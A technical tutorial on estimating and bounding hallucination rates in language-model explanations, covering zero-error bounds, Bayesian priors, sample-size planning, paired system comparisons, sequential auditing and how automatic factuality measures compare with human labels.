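
Such plans work only if the sample has no flawed explanations. If the true rate were 0.05%, half the rate the team wanted to rule out in the second row, a sample of 2,995 would still contain at least one flawed explanation 78% of the time.

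### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the bound. If many teams ran audits and calculated bounds in this way, and all the assumptions held, at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list it as a common mistake to read such a result as a 95% chance that the true value is within the calculated range, which here would mean a 95% chance that fewer than 0.299% of the explanations are flawed.

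Suppose many teams each audit a thousand explanations from a dataset with a true error rate of 0.4%. About 1.8% of the audits will find no errors, and those teams will all report an upper bound of 0.299%, which is too low. The other 98.2% will find at least one error and correctly report a bound of 0.47% or more. The method therefore gives a correct bound more often than the 95% it guarantees, but the bound is wrong in every clean audit.

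Nobody knows how many datasets have a rate of 0.4%, and the equation doesn't provide that number. To assign a probability to the rate itself, the team has to assume which rates were plausible before the audit.

True rates just above 0.299% are nearly as compatible with a clean audit as rates just below it. A clean audit has a 5.5% chance if the true rate is 0.29% and a 4.5% chance if it is 0.31%. Greenland and colleagues list another misreading, that values outside an interval have been refuted.

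### Bayesian answers and their dependence on the prior

Bayesian statistics does give a probability for the rate itself. The team starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes its beliefs about the rate before the audit, and updates it with the results. The prior is usually a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*), because updating it takes only addition. The team adds the number of flawed explanations to *a* and the number of sound ones to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* are roughly equivalent to counts of flawed and sound explanations from an earlier audit.

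A *uniform prior*, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After a clean audit it becomes Beta(1, 1001). The probability that the true rate exceeds *x* is then (1 − *x*)^1001, so the equation for the 95% upper limit is nearly the same as before. The limit is again 0.299%, and with this prior the team can say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below it.

Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give quite different limits. The *Jeffreys prior*, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. A clean audit removes nearly all the weight on high rates but leaves the extra weight near 0%, so the limit drops to 0.19%. *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓), which lowers the limit to 0.15%.

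The choice of prior usually matters little with a large sample, but when an audit finds no errors, it matters however many explanations the team reads. The limits all shrink by the same proportion as the sample grows, so the Jeffreys limit stays at about two-thirds of the uniform one. When an audit finds at least one error and one sound explanation, Kerman's prior is neutral, meaning that the true rate is about equally likely to be above or below the observed rate. A clean audit doesn't meet that condition, so this neutrality is not a reason to use Kerman's prior there.

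In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) favour the uniform prior, one of only two common choices that agree with the rule of three. According to Kerman, they object to priors with *a* or *b* below 1 because these influence the answer too much. If the team has no other information, the uniform prior is the safer choice because it gives the highest limit of the three priors.

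Winkler, Smith and Fryback reject all three kinds of neutrality in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Any prior that is symmetrical around 50% gives even odds that most of the explanations are flawed, and the Jeffreys prior gives a one-in-five chance that more than 90% of them are. No team that had seen a page of the dataset would believe that. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) similarly criticizes the use of such priors in drug trials, calling them "misinformative". Winkler and colleagues recommend an *informative prior*, based on what people already know.

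Winkler and colleagues use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists had long used caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye had caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye's risk, 12 times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with the old dye's risk as its average and a 95% chance that the new dye's risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper limit was 0.11%.

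They also argue that an upper bound can mislead when people put it into a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 had tested negative. With the rule-of-three bound as the test's rate of false alarms, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8%. With the average of an informative prior updated on the 13,000 results, it was 5.3%. The cautious figure for false alarms had made the illness look less likely. (Casey turned out to be healthy.)

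The team could make the same mistake when checking an automatic judge. Suppose the judge catches 90% of flawed explanations and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If the hallucination rate were at its upper bound of 0.299%, 12% of the flagged explanations would be flawed. At 0.1%, the average rate under the uniform prior after a clean audit, only about 4% would be. Using the upper bound out of caution therefore makes the flags look almost three times as reliable.

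The objection to informative priors is that somebody has to choose them. Imagine that the team had earlier audited similar explanations by the same model and found 4 flawed ones in 800. It could count that evidence in full, as Beta(4, 796), or at a quarter of its weight because the topics differed, as Beta(1, 199). Both priors have an average of 0.5%, but they lead to different answers:

| Prior | Average rate after a clean audit | 95% upper limit |
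|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10% | 0.30% |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% | 0.19% |
| Kerman's | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| Earlier audit, full weight | 0.22% | 0.43% |
| Earlier audit, quarter weight | 0.08% | 0.25% |

The same earlier audit can move the limit above or below 0.30%, depending on the weight it is given, and a team publishing its own dataset has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, concede that reliance on prior beliefs "may cause distress for some". They advise settling the prior before collecting data and, where experts disagree, reporting the result for each expert's prior. The team can do this and still report the plain 0.299% first, since readers can check it without trusting anyone's judgment about earlier audits.

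After a clean audit of 1,000 explanations, the rule of three puts a 95% upper limit of three on the *average* number of flawed explanations in samples of that size. Tuyl and colleagues point out that chance adds further variation to any single sample, so it is a mistake to use the same limit to predict what the team would find in another 1,000. In a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, the probability of finding three or fewer is about 94%, and they suggest a "rule of four" for such predictions. The probability that the second sample is also clean is only one half.

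### From "no errors found" to "errors are rare"

The 2023 paper *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)* reports that annotators noticed no invented or misrepresented cases in GPT-4's explanations of legal terms when its prompt included real extracts from case law. It concludes that adding the extracts "overcomes the issue of hallucinations". A count of zero can support only an upper bound on the hallucination rate, not this conclusion, and even the bound depends on several premises.

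For the team's dataset, the argument from "reviewers found no errors in 1,000 explanations" to "at most 0.3% of the explanations people read are flawed" needs five premises. The table shows what happens to the bound when one of them fails and the rest hold:

| Premise | Example of failure | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| The draw was random | 5% of the dataset had no chance of selection | 5.3% |
| The items were independent | The team drew 100 whole groups of ten, with ρ = 0.3 | 1.1% |
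| Reviewers would have noticed errors | Their sensitivity was 60% | 0.50% |
| The categories cover what matters | A quarter of flawed explanations have only errors that the form leaves out | 0.40% |
| Future texts resemble the audited ones | 10% of new questions are of a kind the model has not answered before | 10.3% |

**Random draw.** If 10,000 explanations, 5% of the dataset, could not enter the sample, perhaps because their file arrived late, the audit contains no information about them. In the worst case all of them are flawed, and the bound for the full dataset is 0.95 × 0.299% + 5%, or 5.3%. The late file is probably much like the rest, but the audit provides no evidence for that.

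A team can also spoil a random sample by choosing which result to publish. At a true rate of 0.3%, one audit has a 5% chance of coming out clean. If the team draws three separate samples and reports only a clean one, the chance that at least one is clean rises to 14%. Greenland and colleagues count the absence of this sort of selection among the assumptions behind every confidence interval, and readers usually cannot check it.

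The items are independent if the team draws explanations one at a time. For the 100 whole groups of ten in the table, the effective sample size is about 270, so the 95% upper bound on the hallucination rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/270), or 1.1%.

Kaur warns that using an effective sample size in this formula is only an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of a rate, not the chance of seeing zero errors. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own error rate, is better suited. With the same ρ, it gives a bound of about 0.7%, so the approximation is conservative here.

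Even if ρ is unknown, the team can calculate a bound that holds for any amount of clustering. A group of ten can be clean only if the first explanation in it is sound. So 100 clean groups are no more likely than 100 clean independent explanations, and the bound cannot exceed 3.0%. For the clean sepsis audit, whose events came from only ten case reports, the same reasoning gives a bound of roughly 26%, compared with 0.2% if all 1,517 events were independent.

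**Reviewers who would have noticed.** *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a medical study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. For the audit, sensitivity gives a numerical answer. If reviewers notice a share *s* of flawed explanations, each draw leads to a flag with probability *s* × *p*, and the equation becomes

$$(1-sp)^{1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{0.299\%}{s}$$

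With a sensitivity of 60%, the bound is 0.50%, or about 1,000 flawed explanations instead of 600. At 20% it is 1.5%.

If the reviewers found 45 of 50 planted errors, the team would divide the 0.3% upper bound by 0.9 and get 0.33%. Using 78%, the lower end of the interval for the detection rate, gives 0.38%. Even that may be too low if the model's own errors are harder to find than planted ones. False alarms need no correction because the reviewers flagged nothing.

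Sensitivity also falls when the audit form has no category for some kinds of flaw. If the four-category form covers only 15 of every 20 flawed explanations, as in the earlier example, dividing by 0.75 gives a bound of 0.40%. If it covered none of them, sensitivity would be zero and a clean audit would place no limit on the rate.

The premise that future texts will resemble the audited ones matters only if the team has the model answer more questions. Kaur shows why a clean result on one set of inputs does not, by itself, limit the error rate on another. All the errors may occur on a kind of input that is very rare in the first set but very common in the second. Camburu and colleagues' search for contradictions found such inputs for a network whose ordinary output had looked clean. If one new question in ten is about, say, local folklore, and the original dataset had none, the worst-case error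 rate for the new explanations is 0.9 × 0.299% + 10%, or 10.3%.

Several premises can fail together, and the effects multiply when they concern what reviewers catch. If the form covers three-quarters of flawed explanations and reviewers catch 60% of those, the bound rises from 0.299% to 0.299% / (0.6 × 0.75), or 0.66%. If the team had also drawn whole groups, with an effective sample size of 270, the bound would be about 2.5%, or 4,900 explanations. The result would still be zero errors in 1,000, so it would not reveal any of these failures.

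### Bounds for single categories

After finding no errors, the team may want to report on each category separately, for instance that the audit found no geographical errors. The upper bound on the error rate then depends on how many explanations could have contained such an error. If only 200 of the 1,000 name a place, the bound for geographical errors is 0.299% among all explanations, but 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%, among those that name a place. Someone who plans to use the dataset for geography lessons needs the second figure.

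The rule of three works for any such subgroup, and drug regulators use it for side effects by age and sex, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. It also exposes categories that the audit barely tested:

| Explanations that contain | Number in the sample | Bound on errors of that kind among them |
|---|---|---|
| A date | 800 | 0.37% |
| A place | 200 | 1.5% |
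| A quotation | 40 | 7.2% |
| A conversion between calendars | 5 | 45% |

Published audits have the same problem. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) reports no hallucinations among 32 relations that software had extracted from articles. A relation links two things, as in "Canberra – capital of – Australia", and the researchers compared each of its three parts with the source passage. The upper bound on the hallucination rate is 8.9% of relations. Counting the 96 parts instead lowers the bound to 3.1%, but only if errors in the parts of one relation are independent. The 32 relations also came only from cases where the system had passed a test of its facts, so neither bound covers the cases it failed.

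Counting claims instead of explanations can make a clean audit sound more impressive without adding evidence. The team's 1,000 explanations contain 8,000 claims, which gives an upper bound of 3 / 8,000, or about 0.037%, on the claim error rate. But if errors are independent and each explanation has eight claims, that rate is equivalent to errors in 0.299% of explanations. If errors cluster, the claim bound is too low. If every claim in a flawed explanation is false, the claim error rate could be as high as the share of explanations with errors.

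Some readers may ask whether the four separate bounds need a correction, since the chance that at least one is wrong increases with the number of bounds. A common correction divides the 5% error rate by that number, which would raise each bound from 0.299% to 0.437%.

The correction is unnecessary here. If geographical errors affected more than 0.299% of explanations, then the share with an error of any kind would be at least that high, and a clean audit would have a chance of less than 5%. The same goes for dates, names and coherence. All four bounds follow from a single result, so reporting all four adds no extra chance of being wrong. The team should not add the bounds together and report 1.2%, because the overall bound is still 0.299%.

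The argument also works for the subgroups in the table. If even one of those bounds were too low, the chance of finding no errors in any of the subgroups would be below 5%. The argument fails when the team picks out clean categories from a mixed result. Suppose an audit covers 20 topics, with 50 explanations per topic and a true error rate of 6% in each. Any one topic has a 4.5% chance of coming out clean, and its bound would then be 5.8%, which is below the true rate. The chance that at least one of the 20 topics comes out clean is 60%. If the team singled out such a topic as the reliable part of the dataset, it would need to apply the correction, which raises the topic's bound to 11.3%.

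### If the reviewers had found one, two or three errors

With a few errors, the bound is the rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain that many flawed explanations or fewer only 5% of the time. For *x* errors, the team solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{1000}{i}p^i(1-p)^{1000-i}=0.05$$

When *x* = 0, this reduces to the equation for a clean audit. The general version is the one-sided *Clopper–Pearson limit*. Tuyl and colleagues note that the rule of three is based on this limit.

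| Flawed explanations found | Observed rate | Upper bound | Flawed explanations in the dataset at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 600 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% | 950 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 1,260 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.77% | 1,550 |

One error raises the upper bound by more than half, but the result is still much closer to a clean audit than the phrase "errors found" suggests. The lower bound changes more, because the team now knows that the rate is not zero. *First time seeing a rare event* calculates the two-sided 95% interval after a single event under the Jeffreys prior. For 1,000 explanations, the interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.47%, or roughly 20 to 930 flawed explanations in the dataset.

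With so few errors, a single disputed verdict can change the main result. Suppose the only possible error is an untraceable anecdote about a surveyor. The bound is 0.47% if the team counts it as an error, but if not, the audit is clean and the bound falls to 0.30%. A team that did not decide in advance how to treat untraceable claims should publish both figures.

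## Sample sizes for measuring a rate and comparing two systems

A thousand explanations are enough to rule out a hallucination rate above 0.3% if reviewers find no errors, but other questions need larger samples:

| Question | Explanations to read |
|---|---|
| Is the rate below 0.3%? (if the audit is clean) | 1,000 |
| What is the rate, to within one percentage point, if it is around 5%? | 1,825 |
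| Does a system with a 2% rate make more errors than one with a 1% rate? | 2,300 from each |

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) advises researchers who compare systems to work out in advance how many cases they need to detect a difference that matters. A team planning an audit should do the same.

### Measuring a rate to within a margin

If the true rate is *p*, the rates observed in random samples of *n* explanations scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), known as the *standard error*. When samples contain plenty of errors, the scatter follows the normal curve, and about 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to the desired margin *d* and solving for *n* gives

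$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

Estimating a rate of 5% with a margin of one percentage point requires a sample of 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 explanations, which take about 152 hours to read. A margin of half a point quadruples the sample to about 7,300.

The formula depends on the rate that the audit is meant to estimate. The team can guess this rate from a pilot or assume 50%, which gives the largest sample size because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest there.

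In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect hallucinations and explain its verdicts. Some of the training explanations were written by another language model, and people checked a sample of these. The planned sample size was cautious, based on 99% confidence, an assumed defect rate of 50% and a margin of two percentage points. With 2.576 in place of 1.96 for the higher confidence, the formula gives about 4,150 explanations. The paper doesn't report how many explanations people read or how many defects they found.

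A two-point margin would also be too wide for reporting a low rate. An estimate of 0.5%, plus or minus two points, runs from below zero to 2.5%, five times the estimate. If 21 of 4,150 sampled explanations were defective, the 99% interval would be only about 0.3% to 0.9%.

Planning for a fixed margin with a realistic guess at a low rate is worse, because the formula then asks for very few items. The next table compares a two-point margin with a margin of half the true rate, both at 95% confidence:

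| True rate | Items for a margin of two points | Items for a margin of half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 139 |
| 5% | 457 | 292 |
| 1% | 96 | 1,522 |
| 0.5% | 48 | 3,058 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 15,351 |

If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 48 would contain no errors 79% of the time. For rare errors, the team should choose a margin of error proportional to the expected rate, or estimate only an upper bound.

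### A published plan with three questions

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, give a more useful model for planning. They built AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents at work on benchmark tasks and flag flaws in the benchmark, such as an answer left where the agent can find it. Their appendix works out a separate sample size for each of three questions:

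| Question | Assumptions | Transcripts for people to read |
|---|---|---|
| Is the violation rate below 5%? | People find no violations and would catch 80% of them | 75 |
| What is the violation rate? | The margin is five points for rates up to 10% and half the rate above that; people catch 80% | 177, rounded up to 200 |
| What share of violations do the scanners catch? | 10% of transcripts contain a violation, and the estimate needs 100 violations | 1,000 |

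The first answer comes from the formula for a clean audit with imperfect reviewers. The appendix also gives sample sizes for a stricter threshold of 2.5%, but these are wrong. It lists 99 transcripts for perfect reviewers and 199 for reviewers who catch half of the violations, which are the correct numbers for a 3% threshold. A 2.5% threshold requires 119 transcripts for perfect reviewers and 239 for those who catch half.

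The second answer allows for missed errors too. If reviewers have sensitivity *s*, they flag a share *sp* of the items, and the team divides the observed rate by *s* to estimate *p*. That division also magnifies the sampling error, so the required sample becomes

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-sp)}{s\,d^2}$$

For the 5% rate and one-point margin, the required sample rises from 1,825 to about 2,040 if sensitivity is 90%, and to about 3,100 if it is 60%. Both figures assume that the team knows the sensitivity exactly, but it will only have an estimate.

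The third question was the hardest in practice. Mohl and colleagues oversampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged, but still confirmed only 10 to 62 violations for each type of flaw. They also warn that their normal approximation may give intervals that are too narrow when violations are extremely rare.

### Error bars for small samples and rare errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error with every score on a language-model test and using 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score as the 95% interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept this method for tests with thousands of questions but not for smaller ones. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve.) In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5%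 of the time.

Those simulations spread the true scores evenly between 0% and 100%, but the problem is much worse when errors are rare. At a true hallucination rate of 0.1%, 37% of audits find no hallucinations and get an interval of zero width, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The fault lies in calculating the standard error from the observed rate, which may be far from the true one. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by testing each candidate rate *p* with its own standard error. It keeps every *p* that satisfies

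$$|\hat p-p|\le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate. The two-sided *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities, like the one-sided limit of that name, but allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For 1,000 explanations, the three methods give these two-sided 95% intervals:

| Flawed explanations | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
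| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 2 | −0.08% to 0.48% | 0.05% to 0.73% | 0.02% to 0.72% |
| 10 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| 50 | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.8% to 6.5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

With 50 errors the choice hardly matters. With two, the normal approximation includes negative rates and puts the upper end far too low.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider Clopper–Pearson wider than necessary. That advice is reasonable for test scores in general but less compelling for rare errors, where the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson upper limits are nearly the same. The Wilson lower limit can also be too high. After one error in a sample of 1,000, it is 0.018%, so if the true rate were 0.017%, the interval would exclude it whenever the sample contained an error, which would happen in about 16% of audits.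 Clopper–Pearson has at least 95% coverage at every rate, so it is the better choice for a bound that readers will treat as guaranteed.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which describes a software package for small evaluations, likewise emphasises intervals and effect sizes over significance tests. Its guarantees require a minimum sample size.

### Comparing two systems

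Suppose the team is considering a second model to write its explanations. It expects hallucination rates of about 1% and 2% and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. That chance is the comparison's *power*. The team also accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none. With separate random samples from each system, the number needed per system is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

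The 0.84 comes from the 80% power. For rates of 1% and 2%, the result is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 explanations from each system. Reviewers would have to read about 4,600 in all.

The team can often manage with fewer by giving both systems the same questions. Some questions are hard for any model, and pairing removes the luck of which system happened to get more of them. Suppose both systems explain the same 1,000 answers, with these results:

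| | B sound | B flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **A sound** | 976 | 14 |
| **A flawed** | 4 | 6 |

On the same 1,000 questions, A has 10 flawed explanations and B has 20. *McNemar's test* ignores the 982 questions on which the systems did equally well or badly, because these don't show which is better. Of the other 18, only A's explanation is flawed on 4 and only B's on 14. If the systems were equally reliable, each of these 18 questions would be as likely to go against A as against B, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 3%. A test that treated the samples as unrelated would give about 7% for the same verdicts, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

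The saving depends on how strongly the two systems' errors coincide, measured by a correlation ρ. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared questions as

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[v_1+v_2-2\rho\sqrt{v_1v_2}\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},\qquad v_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

For failure rates of 1% and 2%, a correlation of 0.3 between the two systems' failures reduces the number of questions needed from 2,300 to about 1,660, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to about 1,220. The minimum is about 780, when B fails on every question that A fails on. Reviewers still read two explanations per question.

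In 40 comparisons between small open models on public tests, Kotawala found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's formula assumes pairing.) These models made mistakes in far more than 1% of their answers, so a team whose systems rarely make errors should run a pilot to estimate the correlation between the systems' errors before counting on a similar reduction.

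Sample-size formulas and calculators can also lead to a sample that is too small. Comparing systems that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, requires 1,028 questions. Kotawala checked five formulas and calculators, and three return a figure that becomes 515 when multiplied by 1 − ρ, which looks like a natural step.

Another option is to have each system answer every question several times and average the results. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. This is attractive when a program does the grading, but human graders would take as long to read the extra answers as to read answers to new questions. Under the same assumptions, one answer to each of 1,980 questions would lower the smallest detectable difference to about 4 points.

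These calculations don't protect against inconsistent grading. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), several models judged the same medical answers, and the grades from two of them led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. The same reviewers should therefore read both systems' explanations, in mixed order and without knowing which system wrote each one.

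### What twenty items cannot show

Comparisons often use small samples because careful reading is slow. In the audit by Kim, Lee and colleagues, 4 of 20 explanations were free of errors with direct prompting and 6 of 20 with a debate between models. The Clopper–Pearson intervals for these rates are roughly 6% to 44% and 12% to 54%. The true difference could range from about 17 points in favour of direct prompting to 35 points in favour of debate.

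This sample is too small to show a difference between the methods, even with paired results. If the four successes of direct prompting were all among the six successes of debate, the methods would differ on only two items. If the methods were equally good, two differences would both favor the same method half the time. McNemar's exact test needs at least six differences to reach the 5% threshold, and with exactly six, all must favor the same method. Without pairing, distinguishing success rates of 20% and 30% with 80% power takes about 290 items per method.

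### Stopping an audit early

Reviewers work through a sample over days or weeks, and they may be tempted to check the results along the way and stop once they are good enough. This is *sequential auditing*, and without a stopping rule fixed in advance, it invalidates the bound.

Suppose the team wants to publish an upper bound below 0.5% and will keep reading until it can. It could stop after 598 explanations with no errors, 947 with one, 1,258 with two or about 1,550 with three. Each of these results, taken alone, gives a valid 95% bound. But if the true rate is exactly 0.5%, the team has a 5% chance of publishing a false bound at the first stopping point, and the total chance rises to about 11% by the fourth. If the team went on to 2,100 explanations, it would be 13%.

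A pre-set stopping rule sets when the team may look at the results and requires more confidence at each look. The simplest version divides the 5% risk of a false bound equally among the looks. With four looks, each bound needs 98.75% confidence, and the audit can stop after 875 clean explanations at the earliest, instead of 598. The overall risk of a false bound is then at most 5%, whichever look ends the audit.

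In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) use a less wasteful rule by the statistician Stuart Pocock. It applies the same stricter threshold at every look, chosen so that the overall risk is exactly 5%. With five equally spaced looks, the threshold is about 0.016. Stopping once the margin reached 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation on test results for 206 models that process images and text. The researchers suggest using the same framework for human annotation. However, Pocock's rule as they apply it relies on the normal approximation, so a team that finds only a few errors is safer dividing the risk among exact bounds.

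Some methods let the team check the results after every item. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) constructs intervals that remain valid whenever the audit stops, so annotators can finish as soon as the result is precise enough. But in Kotawala's comparison of leading models on a 12,032-question benchmark, a method of this kind needed about twice as many questions as a single test with a fixed sample size.

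*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) takes a Bayesian approach and argues that the stopping rule does not matter, because the updated probabilities depend only on the prior and the data. That is correct about belief, given the prior, but the stopping rule still matters to a team that wants its published bounds to be right 95% of the time. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian limit falls below 0.5% at almost the same points as before, so a dataset with a true rate of 0.5% would still pass wrongly in about 11% of audits by the fourth point.

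Stopping an audit early because of bad news is less dangerous. If the team will release the dataset only after reading 1,000 explanations without an error, and it finds an error in the 120th, it can stop reading because the audit can no longer pass. It should not report 1 in 120 as the hallucination rate, because an audit that ends at its first error overstates the rate on average. If the team fixes the dataset and audits it again, it has to count the new audit as another look.

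## How audit results compare with automatic measures of factuality

A program can label all 200,000 explanations, while the team's reviewers have time for 1,000. The program's labels are useful only if the team knows which criterion it applies and how often its labels are wrong.

### What each measure computes

The simplest measures compare the words of a text with those of a reference answer. *ROUGE-L* finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. In its basic form, the score is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in both texts. Against the reference "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1 and "Sydney" scores 0. The earlier explanation that calls Walter Burley Griffin British has 31 words and shares one of them with the reference, so it scores 2/32, or about 0.06. Changing "British"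 to "American" corrects the error but doesn't change the score.

Researchers convert the score into a label by picking a threshold. Valjakka and colleagues list earlier studies that counted an answer as correct only if it scored at least 0.3 or 0.5. Either threshold would reject nearly every explanation in the team's dataset, whether true or false.

*BERTScore* compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word in its context, and words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The program matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. This handles paraphrases better, but it still measures resemblance to the reference, so a wrong date may lower the score only slightly because "1927" and "1954" have quite similar embeddings.

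An *entailment model* takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. When the first text is the reference and the second is the explanation, the model tests source faithfulness. A one-word reference implies almost nothing, so even correct explanations fail. Using an encyclopedia article as the first text would instead test faithfulness to the article, which is much closer to what the team wants to know.

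Other programs split a text into claims and look up evidence for each one. Language-model judges are more flexible. Some can search the web for evidence, as a reviewer would. The rest have to rely on the question, the answer, perhaps a reference, and information retained from training.

| Measure | What it compares the text with | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Word or embedding overlap | A reference answer | Similarity, a rough stand-in for source faithfulness |
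| Entailment model | A reference or document | Source faithfulness |
| Claims with retrieval | Passages from a chosen source | Faithfulness to that source |
| Judge without web search | A reference, the judge's memory or both | Whichever the prompt sets |
| Judge with web search | Web pages | Usually factual correctness |

Web search alone does not settle the criterion, since Fan and colleagues' judge searched the web but tested faithfulness to the cited sources.

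### FActScore and its human study

The best-known method of splitting texts into claims comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*. They applied it to short biographies in four steps:

1. A language model breaks the biography into short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. A search program finds related passages in Wikipedia for each statement.
3. A second language model reads the passages and answers whether the statement is true or false.
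4. The program calculates the share of supported statements in each biography, then averages the shares over all biographies, leaving out refusals.

The result measures support in Wikipedia, which is not quite the same as truth. Min and colleagues examined 30 statements that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Seven were marked that way because Wikipedia did not mention them and probably would have if they were true, including a claim that a Korean actor had donated to charities. Another three were annotation errors.

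To test the automatic version, they first had freelancers check biographies of 183 people by three systems of the time, at a cost of about $4 per biography. The freelancers could edit a model's list of statements instead of writing their own. On the tenth of the data that two people labelled, they agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system. The table compares their scores with several automatic estimates:

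| Who or what checked the statements | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA with retrieval | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| LLaMA with retrieval and a word-probability test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| A coin flip | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The paper's summary gives an error below 2%, but no single estimator achieved that for all three systems. The estimator that used LLaMA with the extra test was 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI and within 1.4 points for the other two systems. The ChatGPT estimator was within a point for PerplexityAI but 6.8 points too high for biographies ChatGPT wrote itself. Someone with a new system would need human labels to choose between the estimators. Min and colleagues recommend running both.

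ChatGPT was better than LLaMA with the extra test at judging individual statements, but its overall scores were further off for two of the three systems. Most of its mistakes were accepting statements that Wikipedia did not support, which inflated its scores, while LLaMA's mistakes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. The coin flip also came closer than LLaMA with retrieval alone for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because their true scores were near 50%.

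The automatic version is cheaper. Min and colleagues used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

### Nine hundred answers and seven judges

Valjakka and colleagues compared overlap measures, an entailment model and judges without web search with human labels for factual correctness. They took 300 questions from three public collections and had three small language models answer each one. One person labelled all 900 answers, 401 of them as hallucinated. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271, for a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88).

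The entailment model, which checked answers against only the short reference answers, did little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.03 to 0.05. It missed 6 of the 401 hallucinated answers but also flagged 468 of the 499 answers without hallucinations. With thresholds tuned on part of the data and tested on the rest, ROUGE-L had a kappa of 0.35 to 0.47 but erred in the other direction, missing 195 hallucinated answers. BERTScore did about as well as ROUGE-L, with more false alarms and fewer misses.

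Each of the seven language-model judges received several versions of the instructions. One asked about faithfulness and defined a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer". Another asked about correctness and told the judge not to penalise true details missing from the reference. The kappa ranges below cover the three models that wrote the answers, and the arrows show the change from the faithfulness prompt to the correctness prompt:

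| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, correctness prompt | False alarms among 499 sound answers | Misses among 401 hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 0.62–0.78 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 0.63–0.77 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 0.60–0.69 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
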